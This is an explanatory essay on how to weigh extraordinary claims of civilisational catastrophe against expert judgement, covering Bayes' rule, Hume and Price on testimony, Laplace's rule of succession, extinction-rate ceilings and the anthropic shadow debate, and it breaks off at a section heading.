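# How to weigh extraordinary claims of catastrophe against expert judgement

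## What makes claims of catastrophe hard to judge?

A claim of civilisational catastrophe is a claim that some event will or may kill a large share of humanity or permanently end organised civilisation. People have made such claims about nuclear war, asteroids, famine, the loss of the ozone layer, physics experiments, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who hear these claims cannot check the science, so they rely on general rules for judging what others tell them. Two are especially common. The evidence rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular. The deference rule is that people without expertise should defer to those who have it.

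Suppose a woman with no scientific training hears an engineer say on the radio that a new technology may end civilisation within thirty years. Nothing of the kind has happened before, and many earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. Under the evidence rule, she should want a very strong case before she believes him. Under the deference rule, she should find out what the people who study the technology think. If they think he is a crank, both rules lead her to doubt him. If most of them agree with him, it is harder for her to decide, because she has seen no extraordinary evidence herself, yet the people best placed to judge accept the claim.

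### The terms of the dispute

Researchers set very different thresholds for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 research review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 17 million people on the review's lowest estimate, and between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Civilisational catastrophe, in the sense given above, lies at the severe end of this range, and human extinction is the extreme case. Many writers prefer the term "existential catastrophe", which also covers the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear" what the term means and surveyed several competing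 definitions.

An extraordinary claim is one that was very improbable given what people knew before anyone offered evidence for it. In everyday speech, "extraordinary" also describes claims with enormous consequences, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an entry in an online reference work, separates them with the example of global warming. A physicist who knows how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, but has never seen a temperature record, could predict that more of the gas will warm the planet. That makes the prediction an ordinary claim, even if warming would have terrible consequences or require expensive remedies, because neither affects whether the gas traps heat.

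Others use "extraordinary" more loosely. David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, criticises effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, for claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", including the claim that humanity now faces a very high risk of destroying itself. Thorstad wants strong evidence because such claims are unlikely, but what most observers think is an imperfect measure of how unlikely a claim is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises, also shows how a claim's improbability can be assumed. It finds that the investor Marc Andreessen's argument has an explicit premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and an unstated one that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. Much of the disagreement is over the unstated premise, because someone who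 already expects engineers to build machines that outthink people and are hard to control will find the claim less improbable from the start.

Deference means adopting another person's judgement, or moving strongly towards it, because of who holds it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) describes complete deference as treating an adviser as a "guru", which means believing what the adviser would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence. The judgement of an adviser who is only one's equal gets the same weight as one's own. The number of people who share a judgement can matter as well as their skill. Pettit (2007) opens *When to Defer to Majority Testimony* with a witness who thinks he saw a car run a red light, then learns that most of the other bystanders, who were as well placed and as impartial as he was, report otherwise. Domain experts are people with specialist knowledge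 of the hazard in question, and an expert consensus is broad agreement among them.

In court, the burden of proof determines which side loses if the matter remains unsettled, and the standard of proof is how strong a case that side has to make. In English and American criminal trials, the prosecution bears the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the claimant bears it and need only show that the claim is more likely true than false. No judge assigns the burden in an argument about the end of civilisation, and people tend to assign it to their opponents.

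In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses "burden of proof" in a looser sense, in which the burden is heavier the lower a listener's initial credence in the claim. For example, when a founder announces that her company will be the next Google, a listener starts from a very low credence because hardly any new companies become anything like Google. The founder's burden is to show what makes hers different.

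### Finney's link between the rules

In 2007 the software developer Hal Finney joined the two rules in a blog post, *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. He proposed that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than his own judgement. He imagines opinions on a question forming a bell curve, with the truth a little to one side of the peak. People do better by trusting themselves only if their opinions are closer to the truth than the peak is. These people are all on the same side of the peak, so they make up less than half of the population. On a normal curve, they are about 34% of the population if the average opinion misses the truth by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and about 19% if it misses by a quarter. Everyone would like to belong to this group, but because people are overconfident, feeling that they belong is poor evidence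 that they do.

Finney concluded that the majority view should be the default. If one accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, he wrote, "we should demand a high degree of justification for departing from the majority view". A person may therefore need strong evidence either because her claim is improbable in itself or because most other people disagree with her. Usually both reasons apply, since most people reject improbable claims. But when the majority accepts a warning of catastrophe, the sceptic has to produce the evidence.

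This can be reconciled with the Arbital entry, in which the number of believers has no bearing on whether a claim is extraordinary. In that entry, agreement among prestigious scientists is still evidence, and moderately strong evidence if they seldom agree on something false, but it is used to revise the starting credence, not to set it. Finney was concerned with how far a person should trust her own reading of the evidence, and a person can be a bad judge of even an ordinary claim. Both considerations can be taken into account with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence.

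A more serious limitation is that Finney's majority is all of humanity, whereas the deference rule concerns experts. His reasoning applies to experts only if their errors tend to cancel out, and he granted that his doctrine works best where opinions and biases are varied. The average can be far from the truth if nearly everyone leans the same way, as could easily happen with a hazard that most people have never thought about. Finney's doctrine is an extreme relative of epistemic modesty, the view that one's own opinion deserves no more weight than that of any equally well-placed person. *Modest Epistemology*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, describes modesty as trusting average opinion over one's own even when one has strong arguments.

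### Four situations

How the rules bear on a claim of catastrophe depends on where the experts stand.

**A lone claimant against a consensus of experts.** ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists remain sceptical that a single eruption could wipe out humanity, so both rules favour doubting someone who announces that one will. The claim is harder to judge when the listener has followed the argument and can find nothing wrong with it. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends trusting one's own assessment in some cases of this kind. For example, relying on economics bloggers, he had judged that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. He did not think this was presumptuous, because the bank's governors earned no reward for better policy and no outsider could profit by correcting them, so a mistake could last for years. When new leadership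 expanded the money supply in 2013, he reports, the economy grew by 2.3% after a period of decline.

Thorstad finds this evidence weak. He cites an analysis by Matthew Barnett in which Japanese output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the recession that followed the financial crisis. He also notes that Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky relied on, thought "trillions" was too high. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too, so the episode is a poor test of a lone outsider against a united profession. Yudkowsky's point about incentives does not depend on the episode, and it gives a reason to ask what consequences an expert body would face for being wrong.

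A claim of catastrophe is hard to judge when it is itself the expert consensus, because the rule of demanding strong evidence for extraordinary claims can then conflict with the rule of deferring to experts. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They argued that such organisms would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. A layperson has no outbreak to look at, so the first rule favours holding back and the second favours belief. One response is to treat the experts' agreement as the strong evidence, but this is only as reliable as their record of not agreeing on false alarms.

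Judging a claim also requires knowing how many experts agree and on what. A warning signed by a group of prominent scientists is weaker evidence than a consensus of their whole field. Experts who agree on one step of an argument may also not agree that it leads to catastrophe. Climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the planet, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, academics still debate whether warming could end civilisation.

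Claims of catastrophe are hard to judge when experts disagree. Teams that model nuclear war dispute how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests. One team estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another predicts less soot and milder effects. The deference rule therefore gives no single answer, and listeners can always find an expert who supports the answer they want. The evidence rule seems to favour the milder forecast, but both forecasts rely on the ordinary physics of smoke blocking sunlight and differ over quantities. Experts also disagree about AI. Many leading technologists signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while many research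 leaders think extinction is highly unlikely.

Some claims of catastrophe are hard to judge because no established field studies them. In 2021 Karnofsky argued that this was true of his own forecasts about AI, which neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one. Without experts to defer to, readers have only the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which favours disbelief in anything that sounds wild enough. Karnofsky thought it dangerous to dismiss every claim that lacks expert backing, given what was at stake. A critic could reply that claims of an alien invasion lack expert backing too, and that governments are right to spend little time on them. The lack of research can also change. By 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh could describe a growing body of research on extinction risks, including those from AI, with research leaders on both sides of the debate.

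### What sets catastrophes apart

Claims of catastrophe are harder for laypeople to judge than expert disagreements over diets or interest rates, partly because catastrophes lack precedent. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar cases, such as drivers in the same city. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of such forecasts, argues that extinction through AI has no usable reference class. It makes an exception for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Whether a catastrophe has a precedent also depends partly on the scale considered. The review by ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which was a catastrophe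 for those societies even though humanity as a whole survived.

Feedback is scarce too. Yudkowsky defers entirely to the market on short-term share prices, for example, because traders work hard at predicting them, learn quickly whether they were right, and make money by correcting one another. A person who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% gets no such correction. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and a habit of exaggerating rare dangers hardly shows in a track record. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters with perfect knowledge, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better.

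Mistakes in either direction can also do unusually great harm. People who wrongly dismiss a warning of extinction get no chance to learn from the mistake, and by the time concrete evidence arrives it may be too late to act. These stakes don't make the warning more probable, but they do make better evidence worth seeking. In an example from Arbital, someone buying an expensive house pays for a title check because so much money is at stake, even though there is nothing unusual about someone owning a house. Whether precautions should require less proof when one mistake would do more harm than the other is a separate dispute.

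False alarms do harm. Governments that act on a mistaken forecast may restrict useful research or, in the case of AI, stop developers from releasing their models openly, and the people affected are entitled to an explanation. Attention is also limited. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) lists among the common objections the "Distraction Argument" that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes. As Karnofsky concedes, people throughout history have believed that their own cause had global stakes, and most of them must have been wrong.

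## How much evidence does an extraordinary claim need?

### From miracles to the paranormal

The rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence comes from an old argument about miracles. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, quotes the Anglican writer Arthur Ashley Sykes, who held in 1740 that reports of extraordinary facts lose credibility without "extraordinary proof". The best-known version is in David Hume's 1748 essay "Of Miracles". Hume argued that people trust witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. But experience has also taught them that dead people don't come back to life, so when a witness reports a resurrection, they have experience both for and against believing it. Hume advised believing the witness only if a false report "would be more miraculous" than the resurrection.

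Another of Hume's cases is closer to an unprecedented catastrophe. An Indian prince who has never known cold weather refuses to believe reports of the effects of frost. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly", because the reports resembled nothing he knew, and that only very strong testimony should have convinced him. But frost is real, so someone can apply Hume's rule properly and still reject a true report.

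Earman is dismissive of the maxim in *Hume's Abject Failure*. On the most sensible reading, he argues, it amounts to the claim that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not. The defenders of miracles in Hume's day already agreed that they needed very strong evidence, and they thought they had it. A general maxim could not show that they were wrong.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the principle in terms of probability in 1814, writing that the more extraordinary an event is, the more it needs strong proofs. In the 1970s the sociologist Marcello Truzzi applied the principle to the paranormal. He asked for "extraordinary proof" in a 1975 letter, and his *On the Extraordinary* (1978) added that the amount of evidence needed depends on a person's prior view of the world. Sagan's wording appeared in the *Washington Post* in December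 1977, the earliest use reported in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post on a linguistics mailing list. Sean McMahon, in an essay on the dictum, thinks Sagan probably borrowed it from Truzzi, since both helped found a committee that investigated paranormal claims.

### The rule in numbers

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much evidence is enough. In its odds form, it reads:

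posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the new evidence. For example, a claim with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has prior odds of 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

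Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and someone finds evidence that is 100 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 100). The odds become 100 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. The claim is still very probably false, but it would be a mistake to say that there is no evidence for it. A second, independent item of the same strength raises the probability to about 50%, and a third raises it to about 99%. An extraordinary claim has very low prior odds, so believing it requires extraordinary evidence, meaning a very high likelihood ratio from one item or several combined.

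A likelihood ratio can be very high only when the evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false. If experts would always warn of a real danger, but would also give the same warning in half the cases where there was no danger, their warning only doubles the odds that the danger is real.

Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. The mathematician Charles Babbage analysed this in 1838, and Earman gives a more general version. Each witness's report multiplies the odds by the chance that he would report the event if it had happened, divided by the chance that he would report it if it had not. Even an unreliable witness, who reports the event 90% of the time when it happens and 60% of the time when it doesn't, multiplies the odds by 1.5. It takes 23 such witnesses to raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 10,000 to above 50%.

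This works only if the witnesses make their mistakes separately. If 23 scientists all rely on the same faulty computer model, they will all be misled in the same way, and their agreement is worth little more than a single report. Hume made a similar allowance for independent witnesses. He said he would accept a report of eight days of darkness over the whole earth in January 1600 if authors in every language agreed on it and travellers from foreign countries brought back the same story.

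### Newspapers, lotteries and boasts

Evidence that looks ordinary can have an enormous likelihood ratio. Richard Price, the minister who prepared Bayes's work for publication, made this point against Hume. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of Bayes's essay, partly to refute Hume on miracles. He argued against Hume openly in a 1767 book, which *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's argument.

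Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon facts, such as the birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each fact is less probable than a mistake by the newspaper, so Hume's rule seems to require us to reject all nine. But given the newspaper's record, we should expect six of the reports to be true. Price then turned to lotteries, where any particular result is very improbable before the draw, yet everyone believes the published result.

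Suppose a lottery has 10 million possible numbers and a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. Before the draw, the number 4,170,226 has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. If it wins, there is a 99% chance that the newspaper prints it. If it loses, the newspaper would have to make a mistake, which happens 1% of the time, and print this number out of almost 10 million wrong ones, so the chance is about 1 in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 990 million, and a reader who sees the number in print should raise her credence that it won from 1 in 10 million to 99%.

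Now suppose a man who bought one ticket says he won. A real winner would almost certainly say so, but suppose 1% of people who didn't win would too. The likelihood ratio is then about 100, which raises the probability that he won from 1 in 10 million to only about 1 in 100,000. His claim was initially no less probable than the newspaper's. The newspaper's report is stronger evidence because a mistaken report could give any of millions of numbers and would rarely give this one, whereas everyone who lies about winning makes the same claim.

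*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) uses a similar lottery to show where Hume went wrong. Hume compared the chance that the event happened with the chance that the source is wrong, but he should have compared it with the chance that the source would wrongly report this particular event. A yes-or-no test for a rare disease can be wrong in only one way, so the two comparisons agree and Hume's rule works well. Millican's revised maxim is that testimony cannot make an improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of that particular event would be even less probable than the event itself.

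Price made the opposite mistake. He thought that if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, his word makes any event he can plainly see 90% probable, however improbable it was before. Laplace worked out when this is true. In his example, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports what someone has drawn from an urn.

| What the witness reports | Prior | Chance of this report if it is false | Credence afterwards |
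|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79 out of 1,000, with no reason to prefer any number | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,990 | 90% |
| Number 79 out of 1,000, when he has a stake in that number and names it in one lie out of nine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90 | 7.5% |
| A white ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |

Price is right about the disinterested witness, whose lies could name any of 999 numbers, but wrong about the white ball, because a witness who sees a black ball and lies about its colour can only say it was white. Earman shows that the result is the same for an honest witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten. He concludes that for any fallible witness there is some story too improbable to believe on that witness's word. But a good enough witness could make any story credible if it has some chance of being true.

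### Which case does a warning of catastrophe resemble?

Many warnings of catastrophe resemble the claim of the man who says he won the lottery. Plenty of commentators would announce that civilisation is about to collapse whether or not it was true. Hume thought that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and enjoy passing on stories that cause them. Price agreed that this was a reason for caution. He wrote that people believe at once a report that the first number drawn in a lottery was 1500, but hesitate if the reported number was 1. Both numbers are equally probable, but 1 makes a better story, so someone is more likely to have made it up.

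A warning can also resemble the newspaper. Suppose an astronomer measures an asteroid's path and announces that it will hit the Earth. A random error could have given her any of a vast number of wrong orbits, nearly all of which miss. A false alarm would therefore take both a mistake and a coincidence, so her announcement deserves about as much trust as her other results, even though large impacts are very rare. This holds only if her errors aren't biased towards impacts and she would be just as willing to announce a miss.

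To tell which case applies, a listener has to estimate how often this source would give this warning if there were no danger. Hume's criteria for trustworthy witnesses help with that estimate. He wanted enough witnesses, with enough education not to fool themselves and a reputation to lose, and he wanted the facts to be so public that a falsehood would be discovered. Witnesses' interests matter too, as Laplace's second witness shows. A warning is weaker evidence if it brings its author money or attention, and stronger if it comes from scientists whose own research it would end.

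The number of different warnings from one source also matters. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew analyses the case of Henry, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities. She argues that he loses credibility mainly because he tells several stories about independent events, not just because each is improbable. Suppose the chance of one such meeting is 1 in 100, and 1 person in 1,000 invents stories like these. Henry's first story is about ten times more likely to be true than invented. After an unrelated second story, the two are about ten times more likely to be invented than true, because the truth requires two coincidences while invention still requires only one liar. Someone who has predicted several unrelated catastrophes has the same problem as Henry. Several people who independently reach the same warning are more like Babbage's witnesses.

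Price's argument is also harder to apply to forecasts than to eyewitness reports. His argument relied on the senses, which can judge the height of an eight-foot man as well as that of a six-foot man. An expert who predicts a catastrophe infers it from theory instead, and people who reason well about familiar events may reason badly about unfamiliar ones.

Reasoning from theory can still be enough. McMahon's example is the claim that people regularly inhale molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This sounds absurd, but a breath contains about as many molecules as the atmosphere holds breaths, so once the air has mixed, each breath contains about one of Caesar's molecules. As with the physicist's prediction of global warming, known science already makes the claim probable. Forecasts of famine after a nuclear war also start from known science, but they depend on a long technical argument,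 which may contain a mistake.

### Mistakes and lies as rival explanations

Strong testimony for an improbable claim also makes some other explanations more probable, such as that the witnesses are mistaken or lying. Laplace wrote that when people report events contrary to the laws of nature, their reports make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying, unless an immense weight of testimony supports them. Hume imagined that Queen Elizabeth's doctors, her court and Parliament all declared that she had died and had returned to the throne a month later. He said he would believe that the announcement and the public events that followed had taken place, but would conclude that her death had been faked.

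Suppose a listener assigns a prior of 1 in a million to an extraordinary claim and 1 in 1,000 to a hoax that would produce exactly the same reports. Many detailed reports then agree so closely that ordinary carelessness cannot explain them. The claim and the hoax explain the reports equally well, so the hoax is still 1,000 times more probable, and the listener should be about 99.9% sure that there is a hoax. Her credence in the claim has also risen a thousandfold, to about 0.1%, but more reports of the same kind will not raise it much further, so she needs evidence that a hoax would be unlikely to produce.

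Laplace wrote that if a hundred dice all landed on the same face, people who saw it should believe their eyes only after examining the circumstances carefully and checking with other observers. Once they had ruled out hallucination and trickery, they should accept what they saw, however improbable it was.

*Epistemics* quotes at length from a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to rule out mistakes and lies as explanations for UFO sightings. He counts more than 100,000 reported sightings since 1940. About 5% are "strong", for example because there were many witnesses or physical traces, and he guesses that at least a thousand of these are also "dramatic", meaning that the objects seem to do things no known organisation could. He considers four explanations: mistakes, lies and hoaxes, secret groups on Earth with amazing devices, and secret groups from beyond Earth. He thinks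 mistakes can explain only a modest fraction of the thousand, since most would have to be "closer to gross incompetence" than to a slip, and that hoaxes on this scale would take a large, well-funded conspiracy lasting decades. He therefore gives substantial weight to secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, for at least some of the sightings.

Thorstad objects that Hanson gives no argument for his claim that mistakes are an inadequate explanation. Misperception, poor inference and familiar stories are the usual explanation for witches, ghosts and Bigfoot, and Thorstad asks why UFOs should be different. Hanson replies that he has looked at the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies and that it seems much worse than the evidence for UFOs, but he does not explain how. Thorstad says that without a reason to rule out mistakes, neither kind of secret group deserves serious credence.

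Thorstad's argument is stronger. Hanson's case depends on how many strong, dramatic reports people would produce by mistake, and he has no estimate of that number. He also considers only about 1% of the reports, chosen because they are hard to explain. The most puzzling 1% of 100,000 reports would be hard to explain even if all of them were mistakes. Because mistakes are so common, Hanson's explanation could become the more likely one only if the reports were far more probable under it than under mistake. Thorstad's comparison with ghosts and Bigfoot is a good reason to start with a low credence, but it does not explain any particular sighting. The comparison would count for little if someone produced an object that laboratories could examine.

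Thorstad also disputes the belief that humanity is very likely to destroy itself, which is harder to attribute to deliberate deception. A shared mistake is a more natural explanation, since researchers who read one another's work could all accept the same faulty premise. Critics can support this explanation by identifying the premise and showing what is wrong with it. Believers can answer by showing that people who do not share the premise reach the same conclusion.

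### Is "extraordinary" too vague to be useful?

Deming argues that the rule does harm because Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so critics can apply the word to any idea outside the mainstream and avoid discussing the evidence for it. In one of his examples, a group of geologists proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused an abrupt period of cooling. Sediments of that age contain tiny spheres of glass and carbon, are rich in iridium, and show signs of widespread fires. Pinter and Ishman replied that this was an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence, and that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up the credibility of science. Deming thinks that considering alternative theories is part of a scientist's job.

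He proposes a strict definition based on his reading of Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it, and extraordinary evidence is a larger number of observations supporting it. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that it can hang in the air. The observations must also be of exactly the same thing. Falling stones do not make it extraordinary to claim that a machine can fly, because stones have no wings or engines. The claim that cold fusion (nuclear fusion at around room temperature) produces heat is not extraordinary either, unless many identical experiments have already failed.

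This would stop people from dismissing a theory only because it is new, but it has odd results. Hardly any warning of an unprecedented catastrophe would count as extraordinary, because nobody has repeatedly tried the same thing and seen civilisation survive. Most claims about machines that no one has built wouldn't count either, however badly they fit known physics. Counting observations also gives the wrong answer for lottery results, where a single newspaper report is enough to outweigh odds of nearly 10 million to one.

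The Bayesian definition avoids these problems because it treats being extraordinary as a matter of degree. There is no separate category of claims that people may ignore, and no special kind of evidence. Someone who doubts the impact theory still has to ask how often layers with glass, iridium and soot form without an impact, and then adjust her credence. If she remains unconvinced, she weighs the next discovery starting from her new credence. Pinter and Ishman's worry about credibility is a separate matter, since it concerns what happens to science if the theory is wrong.

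Bayes' rule does not determine what the prior should be. Deming makes a related complaint that Laplace's examples work because he knows what is in the urn. Scientists usually don't know, and calling a claim extraordinary without data assumes what they need to show. Truzzi accepted that how surprising a claim seems depends on a person's background. Suppose two people agree that a warning has a likelihood ratio of 100, but one began with a credence of 1 in 10 and the other with 1 in a million. Afterwards the first should be about 92% confident that the warning is true, and the second should put it at only about 1 in 10,000.

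## How improbable is a catastrophe to begin with?

A prior usually comes from a reference class. Every class that people have proposed for civilisational catastrophe contains zero past cases, but the classes cover vastly different lengths of time, so two careful people can start from very different priors.

### The rule of succession

Laplace found a formula for the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has failed to occur in n trials, and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it occurs on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). He assumed that before the first trial, every possible value of the event's chance p, from 0 to 1, is equally probable. A run of n quiet trials has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each quiet trial counts against the high values of p. Averaging p over what remains gives the formula:

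∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. In the traditional example, a person who knows no astronomy and has seen the sun rise on n mornings should put the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow at 1/(n + 2).

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 200,002 that they die out next year. Civilisation has survived for about 80 years with nuclear weapons, which gives a chance of 1 in 82 that it ends next year. The second figure is about 2,400 times the first. For the next hundred years, the rule gives a chance of 100/(n + 101) of at least one event, where n is the number of years survived so far.

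| Record | Years without the event | Chance next year | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,002 | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 200,002 | 0.05% |
| Civilisation | 10,000 | 1 in 10,002 | 1% |
| Civilisation with nuclear weapons | 80 | 1 in 82 | 55% |

None of these figures is fully reliable. For nearly all of the 200,000 years humans have survived, nobody could build a bomb or a virus, so that record is almost no evidence of what happens when people can. It also shows only that the species never died out, which doesn't rule out smaller catastrophes, such as a plague that killed half of humanity.

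The 80-year record covers the right conditions but is too short to outweigh the rule's starting assumption. With no trials at all, the rule gives any new hazard a 1 in 2 chance of ending civilisation in its first year. Ten years after the invention of the bicycle, it would have given a 1 in 12 chance that bicycles would end civilisation in the eleventh year. The rule is meant for cases where nothing else is known about the hazard, but people know a good deal about both bicycles and bombs.

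Likelihood ratios are a better way to judge what 80 quiet years imply about the yearly risk. Civilisation would have had about a 45% chance of surviving those years if the yearly risk were 1%, and about a 92% chance if it were 0.1%. Survival is only about twice as probable at the lower risk, so someone who was undecided between the two figures should still be fairly undecided. The record is stronger evidence against very high estimates, since a yearly risk of 5% would have left less than a 2% chance of surviving this long.

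The blogger Dynomight similarly argues in *datasets that change the odds you exist* that 62 years without a nuclear war should lower one's estimate of the yearly risk only modestly. Dynomight compares this to a man who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and announces that the hobby is safe. His friends had strong reasons to think it dangerous before he began, and a few months without an accident are too little evidence to change their minds.

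Some methods don't use a record of past years. The doomsday argument treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Being among the first hundred billion or so would be surprising if trillions of people were still to come, but not if humanity ended soon. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to put the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That is at least 400 times the figure from the age of the species, and the whole difference comes from the disputed assumption that one's own place in history is like a random draw.

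### What 200,000 years can rule out

Humanity's long record of survival is more useful for setting a ceiling on natural extinction risk than for estimating it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant yearly rate of extinction, μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and calculated how high μ could be before 200,000 years of survival became implausible. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, humans would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. The yearly risk from natural causes is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the one-in-ten ceiling falls to 1 in 870,000.

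These ceilings cover all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has identified. Other evidence fits them. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years on one recent estimate, which is close to the highest rate the ceiling allows for events that always kill everyone. But human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, so eruptions of this size do not usually kill everyone and are consistent with the ceiling.

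Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors state that their ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. That excludes nuclear weapons and engineered organisms. The ceilings apply only partly to some natural hazards, because air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley. They still limit claims about such a disease. Someone arguing that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would have to show that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

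Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest ceiling for natural risk. This is a rough illustration, since the first number is one man's impression and the second is an assumption. But it shows that a new technology could exceed the natural rate even if its chance of causing extinction were small.

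### Can survivors trust their own record?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. Humans can study their past only because they survived, so they will never find evidence of an event that wiped out humanity.

If a species like ours always took exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of survival behind her, whether extinction was common or rare, and it seems she could learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested how much this could matter. In their simplest model, science arises by chance and could come early or late. If extinction were common, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, and their scientists would find a short history. A long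 history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In this model, the ceilings on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

The bias becomes severe only if an early start is practically impossible. The researchers find that implausible, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

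Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that there is no bias to correct. He compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since he would have found centenarians whether or not it works. In the other, he randomly picks ten young people who follow the diet, and they all live to 100, which is excellent evidence for it. Both groups consist of survivors, but survival is evidence for a hypothesis only if it was more probable under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. Humanity's survival was much more probable if the risk was low, so it is evidence of low risk.

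Thomas also explains why the record appears biased. Suppose a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and life has only a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Most periods that life survives will be quiet, so survivors will find an eruption in only about 1 period in 11, and the true chance is 5.5 times what they observe. But survivors should not multiply their figure by 5.5, because if eruptions were that likely, life would almost certainly have ended long ago. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are less likely, which cancels the undercount, so the observed frequency is a fair guide.

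This argument is persuasive, but it depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, which is disputed. Thomas thinks that a person's ordinary evidence about chances should not change merely because she could not have existed to see another outcome. He imagines a Martian who would have been alive to see humanity die out. She and a human know the same facts about the Earth's past, so it would be odd for their estimates to differ. On either view, the effect on the natural ceilings is small. The nuclear record remains weak evidence mainly because it is short.

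### The most influential century

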